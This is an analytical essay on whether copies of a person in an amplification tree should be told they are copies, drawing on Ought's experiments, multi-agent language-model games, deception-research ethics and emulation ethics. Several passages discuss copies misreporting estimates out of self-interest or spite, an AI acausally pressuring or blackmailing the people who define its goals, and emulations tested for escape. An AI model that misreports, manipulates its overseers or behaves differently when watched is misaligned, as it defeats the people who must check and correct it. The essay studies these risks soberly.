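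The researchers also paid other people to predict the results of the Lego experiment. Nearly everyone guessed that seeing the figures taken apart would discourage the builders, but on average they predicted only about half the real effect. If Hugh is no better at this, then when a designer asks him before the scan how some piece of news would affect his work, he may get the direction right but greatly underestimate the size of the effect.

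### Guessing what the asker wants

A copy that knows what its answer is for may also guess which answer the asker would like. Psychologists call the resulting change in behaviour a demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured it by changing what participants believed the researchers hoped to find. Across eleven standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and they concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

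De Quidt and colleagues reported around 19,000 participants in seven experiments. According to the World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*, most took part through Mechanical Turk, and the experiments measured attitudes to time, risk and uncertainty, among other things. These attitudes matter a good deal in the transport question, which partly depends on how much risk the city should accept.

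Even a small shift in each copy's answers can matter in a tree. Suppose the cost of a design is the sum of 100 estimates from 100 copies, each with a random error of about 1 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a random error of about 10 million. Now suppose every copy also shifts its estimate by 0.13 million in the direction it thinks Hugh would like. These shifts don't cancel, so they add up to 13 million, which is more than the random error in the total.

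Hugh's copies would know what he wants better than a Mechanical Turk worker knows what a researcher wants. But they already share his preferences, so it isn't clear how much a hint would add. The designer can limit the problem by explaining what a figure is for without revealing which design the asker favours.

### People who each see one piece

Ought has come closest to running an amplification tree with living people. It wanted to divide hard questions into pieces for "individuals who don't know the big picture". Ought (2018) describes experiments in which seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations worked on reading comprehension questions from an American college entrance test. Each person saw one part of the tree at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer the question there or split it into smaller questions.

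These participants understood the structure very well, because they discussed their strategy in a chat and had a shared document of suggestions. Even so, questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. They also hadn't settled on rules such as whether to return time they couldn't use. Copies of Hugh would have an advantage, because he could decide on such rules before the scan and every copy would remember them.

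Ought also ran a relay, in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then passed it to somebody new. Goldhaber and Evans, in *solving math problems by relay*, report that 103 programmers attempted 40 problems and solved four. One problem went through 41 players without success, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

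The players knew that they would have to hand their work on, much as a copy might know that it ends tonight. But Ought found that they usually needed several attempts to learn to do this well. At first they tried to make as much progress as they could instead of leaving the problem in good order for the next person. So it may not be enough to tell Hugh's copies that they can't come back to a question. If they all come from one scan, none of them can learn from a second attempt, so Hugh should practise before the scan. For an imitator, the designer could leave Hugh's early attempts out of the training examples.

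One player described making the most progress when the previous notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the whole problem. At other times the player opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. Giving a copy the full history of its question has the same drawback, though a smaller one if the copy has a day to work. In the same discussion, Goldhaber and Evans' readers heard about research in which people passed on advice about using a tool. Explaining a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person experimented less. Telling a copy some things about the tree, such as what every earlier copy thought the answer was, might have the same effect.

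Ought then moved from answering questions in pieces to checking answers in pieces. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a version in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest. The judge could ask the experts questions, and a new judge then assessed each pair of replies in the same way. One tree was still unfinished after two months and 195 assignments. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but they mostly didn't, and even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or text. Ought concluded that several people should do each piece.

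*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) measured how accurately judges could evaluate claims about film reviews they hadn't read. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. The experiment covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

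The judges were right about 55% of the claims when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument had a further layer of smaller claims. Ought chose the cut-offs behind these figures after seeing the data, and the experiment did not establish that two layers were better than one. With two layers and the best cut-offs, the judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

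Most of the serious errors occurred because the judges couldn't see relevant evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, and the remarks that made this clear were scattered through the review. With a plainer cut-off, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that some key evidence was missing.

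Telling these judges more about their position in the tree probably wouldn't have helped, since they could already see that they had only a few quotations. They still tended to believe what they read, and on average rated most of the false claims more likely to be true than false. A copy that knows it has only one piece of a question may be just as overconfident.

Different human judges often gave very different estimates for the same step, and with two layers the best cut-off effectively followed the most sceptical judge. Identical copies who saw the same step would all be equally sceptical, so asking seven of them would help no more than asking one.

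None of Ought's experiments compared people who understood the tree with people who didn't. Ought tried to keep judges from seeing several steps of the same argument, and excluded judgments from those who said they had. The results show what goes wrong when people work on isolated pieces, but not how much telling them more would help.

### Models that call copies of themselves

A language model can also answer questions in a tree, and then the nodes really are copies. A recursive language model passes a subquestion to a new instance of itself and continues when the reply arrives. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each instance reads only its own question, its own work, and the replies to its subquestions. It never receives the question above it, so its position in the tree is hidden by design unless someone writes it into the subquestion.

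*Recursive Language Models* (2025) found that models with one layer of such calls generally solved the tasks they could solve by other methods, as well as some they couldn't. But models differed in how they used the calls. On one set of tasks, a Qwen model made about 500 calls on average when it succeeded, far more than GPT-5 did. A smaller Qwen model tended to make more calls when it failed.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tried a second layer and found that accuracy often fell. Some instances supplied physical and mathematical constants from memory when they should have searched the text. Others treated their final answer as a scratchpad and returned raw code. On one question, a model spent more than twelve minutes printing its working and never gave the answer in the requested form. The instances that returned code may have needed to be told more clearly who would read their output.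 For Hugh's copies, the card on the desk would cover this with its line that the person who asked will see only what they write.

How a copy thinks of the other copies may also affect its work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble treating one another as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Hugh's machine is a tool in this sense. Telling him that it contains other Hughs might make him think of it more as a group of colleagues, though the tree would still have a clear hierarchy and each copy would still live for only a day.

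*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running one model, that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This shows that large numbers of copies can do difficult work together. But a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a copy's mistaken beliefs about itself are unlikely to affect the result.

### Learning that the others are copies of oneself

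Two studies come closer to the question of status, because they changed what someone believed about who else was involved. In the first, Trouche and colleagues showed people their own arguments as if they were someone else's. Among the participants in that study's first experiment who didn't notice the trick, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, and the share who ended up with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. Trouche and colleagues say that people are "selectively lazy" and are better at finding faults in an argument when they think it is someone else's.

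A copy that knows the machine's replies come from other copies of Hugh might therefore not check them carefully enough. This is an argument for hiding the source of the replies, which the designer could do while still telling the copy that it is a copy. But the researchers had also told these participants that they had earlier given a different answer, so the participants disagreed with the argument they were reading. People examine an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. A copy that asks about the tunnel may have no opinion yet, and the experiment didn't test that case.

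Hiding the source also makes Hugh more likely to count one opinion three times when the replies agree. The designer would have to weigh this against the benefit of him checking each reply better.

In the second experiment, reported in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two language models played a game for twenty rounds. Each round, each model received 10 points and could put any of them into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. Each player finished the round with 10 points if both kept everything and 16 if both contributed everything. But a player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing unless it expected the other to match it. Knowing that the other player was a copy of itself would be a good reason to expect that.

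In the first study, Long and Teplica sometimes told the models that they were playing against themselves when they were really playing against a different model. This changed contributions by up to about four points a round. Models instructed to put the common good first mostly contributed less, and models instructed to maximise their own points mostly contributed more. Llama 4 Maverick didn't follow this pattern.

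In the third study, four instances of the same model actually played together. When told this and instructed to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The third study also had more players than the first and used different wording, so the results don't show that true statements work better than false ones.

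In the first study, the models received a reminder of the rules and the opponent's name every round. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the reminders and remarked at the seventh that they seemed to be stressing competition. This was rare, but it suggests that a notice about copies should appear once at the start of a sitting rather than with every reply.

All four models are old now, and the game measured cooperation rather than the accuracy of answers. It also gave the models information about the other players, which differs from telling a copy about itself.

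### An experiment that would help

A reader of the relay report asked how work divided among different people compares with work divided among "versions of you" at different times. A similar experiment could test whether people work better when they know their collaborators are models of themselves. No author seems to have proposed one in detail, but it would be feasible now.

Each participant would first answer about a hundred estimation questions alone and explain their reasoning. A language model would learn from most of these answers to predict what that person would say. The researchers would use the rest to check that it was really a model of that participant, by testing whether it repeated the person's particular mistakes more often than a model of somebody else did.

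In the main session, participants would estimate things with known answers, such as the cost of a finished tunnel, using a model's replies to several subquestions. Half would get replies from the model of themselves, and half from a model of another participant. In each half, the researchers would tell some people the truth about where the replies came from and tell the others the opposite. The researchers would measure the accuracy of the final estimates, how often people corrected a wrong reply, and how much more confident they became when replies agreed.

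Someone who favours telling the copies should expect people to do best when they know the replies come from a model of themselves, because they would look for their usual mistakes and wouldn't treat agreement as independent support. Someone who favours concealment could cite Trouche and colleagues and predict that people would correct more errors when they thought the replies came from a stranger. Both could be partly right, since people who know the source might judge agreement better but check each reply less carefully.

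To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of wrong replies that people correct, the experiment would need about 1,600 wrong replies in each of the four groups. If each participant saw eight, that would take 800 people in all, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble one another. Chandler and Kapelner recruited three times as many, though for a much shorter task. Half of this experiment's participants would hear something false, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards.

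This would still only test what people do when they know that others are copies of them, since every participant would rightly believe that she was the original. To test the effect of knowing one's own status, the researchers could give each model the same questions under two sets of instructions. Both sets would say that it had one session, could contact nobody and couldn't return to the question, but only one would add that it was a model of the participant. Keeping the limits the same would separate the effect of status from the effect of the limits.

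Supporters of telling would expect the extra line to help the model notice problems that the instructions didn't mention, such as outdated information, while supporters of concealment would expect it to make the answers less like the participant's own. A language model told that it is a model might, for example, drop the participant's way of thinking and answer as a general assistant. If that happened, it would be a good reason to leave the line out for imitators, but not necessarily for emulations, which would react to the news as Hugh would.

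## Whether copies trust the task and answer honestly

The argument so far mostly depends on a copy trying to give the best answer it can. A copy that knows its answer will influence something important may instead write whatever makes its preferred outcome more likely. If a copy catches the designer in a lie, it may doubt everything else it has been told about the task and stop trying.

### Why Hugh would mislead Hugh

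Suppose the copy pricing the tunnel has come to like the first design. It believes the tunnel will cost 100 million but could report 80 million. The Hugh at the root will weigh cost against service much as the copy would, and he has more of the facts. If the copy wants the city to get the design that a well-informed Hugh would choose, a false figure can only make that less likely. This is an advantage of asking copies, since an outside expert with different tastes might have a reason to misreport the figure.

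The advantage disappears when what Hugh wants depends on whether he is the original or a copy. Suppose a copy knows that it will end tonight and that the designer gives more time to unfinished questions. It then has a reason to report that the tunnel needs another week's study. A copy that believes it is the original expects to go home this evening, so it would rather finish. Concealment keeps the copy's interests in line with those of the original Hugh.

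Self-interest can also be a reason to tell copies what they are. If Hugh owns a flat beside a station planned for the second design, he would gain from the city building that design, and a copy that thinks it is the original would expect to gain too. A copy that knows it is a copy knows it owns no flat, and may care about the original's finances only as one might care about a brother's. No author seems to have compared these two effects, and which is larger will depend on the question.

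A copy at the bottom of a large tree might think that its answer hardly matters. In the transport example, the first design costs 100 million more than the second, and Hugh would pay up to 150 million more for it. Suppose the first design's cost is the sum of 100 estimates, each by a different copy. If one copy adds a million to its estimate, Hugh still chooses the first design. If all 100 do, the gap grows to 200 million and he chooses the second. A copy that thinks the others are strangers may see no point in cheating, but one that knows they are copies can expect them to reason as it does, and may feel that it is deciding for all 100.

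### An AI whose goal depends on the answer

The temptation would be far greater if the answer determined what a powerful AI tried to do. Christiano (2012) described such a case in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, four years before he wrote about HCH. An emulated person deliberates in a hypothetical environment with practically unlimited computing power, and the process outputs a number that the AI aims to maximize. The person can arrange for the number to be high if the AI acts well and low if it acts badly. The AI doesn't have to run the process, because it can reason about what the output would be. Christiano knew of no earlier precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible, but he didn't think this one solved the problem of controlling AI.

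A LessWrong thread about the proposal, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, contains most of the published discussion of whether such a person would answer honestly. One commenter compared the person to a kidnap victim who must spend the rest of their life in a box, working on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure someone named Brad of cancer. After ten years the victim might be ill or resentful, and "might give the wrong answer just out of spite". Entertainment might distract them from the question. If the simulation stopped as soon as they answered, they might think mainly about their own death.

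Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would begin by making a very pleasant place to work, and perhaps a community to work with. But he mentioned another way the person's values might change. Anyone who found apparently infinite computers in the room would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and he said this discovery would change his own views about "the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals". He didn't say in which direction, but people who learn that they are hypothetical will presumably give such people more moral weight.

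Hugh's copies have less reason to be spiteful, since he volunteered and each sitting lasts a day. Still, a spiteful copy would do more harm than a tired one. The next reader may catch mistakes made from tiredness, but a spiteful copy knows exactly what Hugh checks and could put errors in the parts he skips.

The change in values applies to Hugh's copies more directly. Suppose the question at the root is how the law should treat emulations. If the copies know they are emulations, a billion Hughs with a stake in the answer are advising the only one who isn't an emulation. They may also understand the subject better than he does, because they know what being an emulation is like. He would have trouble telling how much of their advice came from that understanding and how much from self-interest. None of this matters much for a question about tunnels, because the copies have no special stake in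 the answer.

### Threats that nobody sends

Another commenter in the 2012 thread worried that the AI could influence the person. The AI does best if the person defines the number so that it is easy to increase. The AI can't send a message into a hypothetical room, but the person may try to predict what it will do, and an accurate prediction depends on what the AI is like. The commenter called this influence "acausal control" and thought it was a strong argument against the whole approach.

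Suppose the person is choosing between a strict definition, which rewards the AI only if human lives go well, and a lax one, which rewards it for almost anything. Suppose also that the AI is disposed to do great damage under the strict definition and little under the lax one. If the person predicts this correctly, they may choose the lax definition to avoid the damage, and the AI benefits without sending any message. If the person never makes the prediction, the AI gains nothing from this disposition.

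A commenter in the thread answered that the hypothetical process should take no input and "output its result blindly". If the people inside never listen to the outer AI, it can't control them. They could still give it control by running a copy of it to see what it would do, but the commenter saw this as covered by a general rule against running dangerous AIs inside the process.

Others in the thread thought the people inside might relax the rule once they understood enough. Christiano wanted to leave them free to simulate the AI, partly so they could watch it reasoning about them when they decided how to reward it. The protection the rule gives them therefore depends on their own judgment.

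An amplification tree can't follow the rule strictly, because every copy has to read a question. In Christiano's later recipe, the predictor writes the training questions, so a predictor with its own aims could give Hugh a manipulative one. QACI comes closer to following the rule, because the week is over before anyone launches the AI. But its user, who knows that an AI will act on the result, may try to predict that AI.

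In 2013, cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev) announced another argument against Christiano's proposal without saying what it was. It drew on "basilisks", the forum's name for threats that work on people simply because those people can foresee them. The forum had banned the subject. Slepnev wrote that there was only one obvious way to combine basilisks with the proposal, and that Christiano had agreed the argument was serious. Some readers replied that blackmail was a danger to many kinds of AI, not just this design. One reader thought the problem too speculative to be the proposal's biggest weakness. Another pointed out that the people inside the process could notice any problem the forum could, and could refuse to bargain until they knew how to do it safely.

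Slepnev's hint fits an argument like this. The hypothetical person has enough computing power to predict powerful AIs in detail, including AIs that don't exist yet. Any of these AIs might gain from being the kind that punishes people for choosing a definition it dislikes, as long as the person foresees the punishment. As the person gets better at prediction, more of these threats can affect them.

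Hiding from a copy that it is a copy gives it little protection against blackmail. To give in to such a threat, a copy has to know that an AI's goals depend on its answer, foresee what the AI would do, and care about the harm. It doesn't have to know that it is a copy, and a living person writing an AI's goals would be open to the same threat. Hiding the purpose of the answer protects a copy much better, because a copy that thinks it is proving a lemma can't be blackmailed about an AI's goals. But a copy that doesn't know the purpose may do worse work, for the reasons given in the last section.

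Not knowing that they are copies helps protect copies against threats to torture them, like the one in the letter to Dr. Evil, because someone who is certain that he is the original has nothing to fear from such threats. But a single letter can remove that certainty, so a designer shouldn't rely on it.

A single copy with one day probably couldn't predict a superhuman AI. The tree as a whole might, if Yudkowsky is right that copies could mechanically carry out a computation that none of them understands. A million copies could each do a small step of the prediction, and the threat might become readable only when the results reached the root. The living Hugh, who knows he isn't a copy, would then have to resist it.

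### Finding out that the designer lied

Suppose Hugh is 95% sure that the designer tells copies only the truth, and thinks that otherwise any given statement is as likely to be false as true. He should then be 97.5% confident in each statement on the card on his desk. Later he discovers that the designer lied about the phone line being broken. He now knows that the designer doesn't tell copies only the truth, so his confidence in every other statement he can't check should fall to 50%. Those include the claims that somebody will read his answer and that the machine's replies come from people who know what he knows.

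Hugh may be more forgiving than this if he understands why the designer lied about the phone and sees no similar reason to lie about the rest. The designer could help by agreeing on the lie with him before the scan: "We will tell your copies that they are the original, and everything else we tell them will be true." But every copy would remember the agreement, so a copy told that it was the original would know that copies are told the same thing.

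Experimental economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Most of their laboratories forbid researchers to deceive participants, whereas psychologists often allow it. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, describe the worry that deception makes participants suspicious and leads them to second-guess what the experimenter wants, which distorts their behaviour. Because laboratories share participants, a researcher who lies benefits, while everyone who later recruits those people bears part of the harm. When others argued that the evidence showed little harm, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) replied in *The Costs of Deception* that this conclusion rested on a selective sample of the studies.

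Another review by Hertwig and Ortmann, *Deception in experiments* (2002), found evidence that people who have been deceived first-hand are likely to become suspicious, but surprisingly few studies of whether merely learning that researchers deceive others has the same effect. This gap matters for a tree because copies from a single scan start with only Hugh's experience of deception, and most of what they know about the designer's honesty is what Hugh had heard.

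Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested how being deceived affects people later. At a laboratory in Berkeley, 261 people played a trust game. One player received $20 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. In five of the ten sessions, 132 people played with each other, as they had been told. In the other five, 129 people believed they had human partners but played against a program that imitated earlier participants. The researchers told them the truth while they waited for their money.

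Three to four weeks later, a different researcher ran new sessions open to anyone from the first round. Of the people who had been deceived, 51% returned, compared with 58% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among women, 43% of the deceived and 66% of the others returned. Among men, the deceived were more likely to return, at 65% compared with 48%, but the evidence for this difference was weaker. Only the result for women remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

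Deception also seemed to matter more to people who had been unlucky. The researchers paid each person for one round drawn at random, and the last round usually paid less. Among those who drew the last round, 40% of the deceived came back, compared with 62% of the others. For people who drew an earlier round, the two figures were nearly identical. Jamison and colleagues suggest that the unlucky players may have wrongly suspected further cheating, for example that the researchers had chosen the worst round on purpose. A designer should worry about doubt spreading in this way, although the result was not statistically significant after the correction.

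Those who returned played three games. On the whole, the deceived players were about as generous as the others, although Jamison and colleagues had expected them to suspect that their partners were computers again and to treat them less generously. When asked to divide $20 with a stranger, the deceived players kept $14.92 on average, and the others kept $14.58. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 68% of the deceived players and 65% of the others chose betrayal.

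The difference appeared in a game without a partner. Players made ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery. The risky one became more attractive each time, so a careful player would switch to it once and stay there. Nine of the 65 deceived players switched back and forth, compared with two of the other 77. Jamison and colleagues think that these players may no longer have taken the research seriously. The result rests on only eleven people, but if the effect is real, lying to copies could make them careless in a way that their readers wouldn't notice.

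Jamison and colleagues couldn't separate changes in behaviour from changes in who came back. More than half of the deceived women didn't return, probably including those who minded the lie most. A copy that resents being lied to can't leave and still has a question to answer, so the laboratory results may underestimate how badly a deceived copy would work. The participants also learned only that a partner in a game was a computer, which is far less upsetting than learning that you won't see your family again.

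Other evidence suggests that suspicion has little effect. A study described in the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* compared behaviour across several tasks and samples. In the main comparisons, every confidence interval for the effect of suspicion included zero, and a follow-up analysis found that the absence of an effect was over 30 times more likely than an effect. USC's *To deceive or not to deceive* summarises a survey in which fewer than 20% of students knew that their economics laboratory had a policy against deception, and most said they would probably return even if researchers deceived them. The policy was meant to protect students' trust in researchers, but these students may not have had that trust.

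In the older psychology experiments that Jamison and colleagues review, people who admitted that they suspected deception were less likely to go along with unreasonable statements just because others had agreed with them. A suspicious copy might also be slower to accept three matching replies from the machine, which would be an improvement. Warning people that an experiment might include false information tended not to change their behaviour, though the evidence was mixed. A designer could therefore tell Hugh before the scan that some of what his copies hear may be false, without necessarily spoiling their work. This would give the copies less reason to feel betrayed, but it would also make the card less believable.

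Imitators can learn distrust from their training data. If a designer tells living participants "you are a copy" and corrects this afterwards, as an ethics committee would probably require, they will arrive at their next session knowing that the designer lied to them. The model then learns from what they write while distrusting the designer. The designer could use each person for only one session, but would then need a great many people, and HCH is supposed to imitate one person.

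### Language models and what their developers tell them

Language models are the only systems that people already run in many copies and can talk to about being copies. Long and Teplica's game, in which players contribute points to a common pot, gives some evidence of how much a model's behaviour depends on what it is told about the other players. In their first study, telling models that they were playing against themselves made a difference of two to three points in the first round for every model except Llama 4. No one had made a move before then, so the difference came from the statement alone.

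But much of the effect disappeared in the second study. Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked the models for an explanation before each move. When Claude Sonnet 4 had selfish instructions and its opponent was a GPT-4o instructed to favour the common good, Claude contributed 3.9 points more per round in the first study if told it was playing itself, but 0.3 points less in the second. Qwen3's increase in the same position fell from 4.2 points to 0.2. Long and Teplica describe the effect as slightly less pronounced in the second study, which seems too mild for these cases. They changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered.

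It is also unclear what the models took the statement to mean. The instructions never used the word "copy" and only gave the opponent's name, as in "You will play a game with GPT-4o." A model would understand this as "you will play against yourself" only if it knew its own name. In one game, Sonnet 4 noticed that it was playing with "Claude Sonnet 4" and concluded that its opponent was an AI and not a human, but didn't remark that it was the same AI. In other games, models mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities, but mostly they didn't discuss it.

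In the first two studies, researchers lied to the models about their opponents, but did not tell the models afterwards or check whether they had noticed. The results are therefore some evidence of how copies might treat one another, but they do not show whether a model trusts people less after catching them in a lie.

Some developers now tell their models a good deal about the situation those models are in. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules it might have been given. The document explains that all copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they tend to make the same choices and mistakes. It also says that Anthropic cares about being honest with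 Claude, but tests it in artificial scenarios when a real test would be dangerous or impractical. Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

This resembles the open-status notice, which gives every copy the same true account, including that some situations aren't what they seem, and leaves each copy to wonder whether its own is one of them. The document also lists several Claude models among its authors. A designer could do something similar by having Hugh write the notice for his own copies before the scan. The copies would remember writing it, so they would have less reason to suspect a trick.

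In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden makes a practical case for honesty. People may one day want to make deals with AIs whose goals differ from their own, and an AI has little reason to accept an offer from people who regularly lie to it in tests. He suggests, among other things, that a company set aside a phrase and never lie in a message that contains it. The company could then keep running deceptive tests and still have a way to be believed.

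Hugh could agree on such a phrase with the designer before the scan, and every copy would know it. It would work well for a designer who tells the copies the truth, or who says nothing about their status but wants them to believe the city is real. It wouldn't help a designer who wants to tell them they are at home, because a copy would notice the phrase was missing from that message.

Models are weak evidence about how a person would react to any of this. A model loses nothing by reading that it has many copies, but an emulation of Hugh would learn that the home and family he remembers belong to somebody else. Developers also train their models to take a certain attitude to being copied and tested, so a model's calm may reflect that training. Hugh has had no such training, and giving it to him would change the judgment that the tree was built to use. The reactions in Long and Teplica's game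 also varied with the model and the wording, so it would be hard to say which reaction to expect from Hugh.

These studies of models are better evidence about imitators, which are also models. But the studies used general assistants, while an imitator learns to write what Hugh would write. If Hugh would become careless or vindictive after discovering a lie, a faithful imitator would do the same when its prompt described that discovery, no matter how trusting the model was before it learned to imitate him.

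## Whether deceiving a copy wrongs it

If a copy never discovers that the designer lied to it, the lie can't damage its trust, but it may still wrong the copy. Suppose that Hugh's copies are emulations with experiences, and that what happens to them matters for their own sake, as it does for a living person. (If imitators turned out to have experiences, much of this would apply to them too.)

In the transport example, a copy that thought it was at home planned to ring Marta in the morning, and its tunnel estimate was worse as a result. The copy will make the same mistake about its own life, spending its one day as if it had thousands more. It may work through lunch because it means to take Friday off, or put off an apology to its brother until the weekend. If it knew it had only one day, it might still choose to work on tunnels, or it might write its brother a letter for the designer to deliver.

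Nobody seems to have written about this wrong in an amplification tree, but philosophers have written about deceiving emulations for other reasons.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an imaginary emulation called Emma. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To check that she won't turn against humanity before releasing her, the company often tricks her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world and can copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her, including destroying copies of her, making her suffer, brainwashing her and deceiving her.

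The company can learn how Emma would act when free only by making her believe she is free, because a prisoner who wants to get out will behave well whatever he plans to do afterwards. Since Emma is intelligent, the company has to tell many lies to maintain that belief. Bradley and Saad argue that even someone who thinks lying is sometimes acceptable should object to deception on this scale that isn't mainly for Emma's benefit. We condemn much smaller lies, such as lying about military service to gain an advantage, even when nobody is greatly harmed.

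Two details of the story are closer to Hugh's situation. OpenMind develops a way for Emma to split a problem among copies that exist just long enough to solve their parts and report back. It also finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. A designer who lets Hugh's copies think it is an ordinary Tuesday also uses short-lived copies that have a false belief about their situation. The vacation story only gets better work out of Emma and doesn't make anyone safer, and the main reason for deceiving Hugh's copies is also to get better answers.

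Hugh's copies have a much easier time than Emma, who goes through millions of years of experience while OpenMind reshapes her values. The copies do a day's work and believe one large lie. Even so, a designer might use either of two defences that Bradley and Saad consider on the company's behalf.

One defence is that Emma's life is good on balance, and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad reply with a comparison from Schwitzgebel, who points out that he couldn't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by saying he had once supported a large pay rise for her. In Hugh's case, the designer could also create the same copy and tell it the truth, so the defence works only if the designer would never have run a tree of informed copies.

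The other defence is that treating Emma well would lead to something worse, for example by letting a less scrupulous company win the race. Bradley and Saad are sceptical, because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the good of their own group, and because companies that reason this way create the race they fear. They don't claim that such treatment could never be justified. A designer has a far better case for deception if the tree's answer would decide the goals of a powerful AI than if it would decide where to dig a tunnel.

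A designer who doubts that emulations have moral standing still has to justify how they are treated. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter about as much as a human's. They argue that even a 1% chance calls for a justification, since we don't let airlines or drinks companies impose risks of that size on people.

### The rules for experiments on people

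Psychologists have long deceived people to get good data. Some researchers think this is rarely if ever justified, because it prevents truly informed consent, fails to respect people's dignity and can upset them (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, citing Baumrind 1985). But standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception under certain conditions. The association is revising the code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* lists an August 2026 session on the current draft. The code doesn't cover emulations, but its conditions are a useful test.

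The study must have significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value. A tree that helps a city choose a transport system might meet this condition, but many of the copies in it probably wouldn't be needed. For example, if a copy would spend its only day looking up the price of steel, a clerk could do that job instead, and nobody would have to lie.

There must also be no feasible way to get the result without deception. A designer can't claim this without having tried telling some copies the truth. If the task is to prove a lemma, copies who know they are copies would probably do just as well. The condition is easier to meet when the designer wants to know how Hugh would judge something on an ordinary day, such as how much risk the city should accept, because telling a copy what it is changes the judgment the designer is trying to measure.

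Psychologists' ethics code forbids deceiving people about research that can reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Concealment seems to satisfy this rule if the secret holds, because Hugh's copies then have a pleasant enough day. But a designer who has recruited a Hugh who knows about the project should expect many of his copies to work out the truth and be upset. The rule was also presumably written on the assumption that participants would survive the experiment. Hiding from a copy that it will end tonight is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to stop researchers from luring people into something dreadful.

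Finally, the researcher must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection does, and must let people withdraw their data. If Hugh's copy stops as soon as it has answered, no part of this condition is met. The designer could keep the copy running for another half hour to explain the deception, but would then have to tell it that it is a copy and will stop when the half hour is over.

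Guidance from Oklahoma State University lists "inflicted insight" among the possible harms of deception research, meaning that participants learn something painful about their own flaws. Someone who learns in an experiment that he gives in too easily to authority can go home, think about it and perhaps change. A copy's insight would be far more painful, and the copy would have no time to act on it.

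If copies could withdraw their answers and 1% of those in cousin_it's ten-level tree did so, the designer would have to replace about 11 million answers and deceive another copy to get each one. Rerunning the same copy in the same room with the same question would probably lead to another request to withdraw.

So the debriefing rule forbids using a copy that ends once it has answered, however valuable its work is. To follow the rule, a designer would have to let the copy live on long enough for the truth to be of some use to it.

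### The original agreed to it

The obvious defence is that Hugh consented. Copying might even make consent easier to get than in ordinary research. Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) mentions in passing that simulated tests could be more ethical than ordinary ones because participants could consent. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* suggests that people could consent to researchers using their "mindfiles" to create "mindclones" if they were fully informed of the risks. Alternatively, a guardian such as a review board could consent for a being that can't consent to its own creation.

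Bradley and Saad don't think consent can justify what happens to Emma. The company would need her consent before starting the process that makes her able to give it. Her consent should be informed, but the process depends on deceiving her. And her mind changes so much during it that consent given at one stage may not last until the next. The volunteers whose brains the company scanned were eager to take part, but Emma is a mixture of thousands of them, so none could speak for her as Hugh might speak for his copies.

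Hugh's position is better because he existed before the project, his values are his own, and the designer can tell him everything before the scan. His copies have changed very little by the time they start work.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. But they don't think consent reliably protects an AI if somebody has engineered that consent, or if an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". In cousin_it's tree, one person's consent creates more than a billion workers. A designer who asks twenty people with good judgment and picks the only one who agrees has selected for compliance, even if nobody pressured that person.

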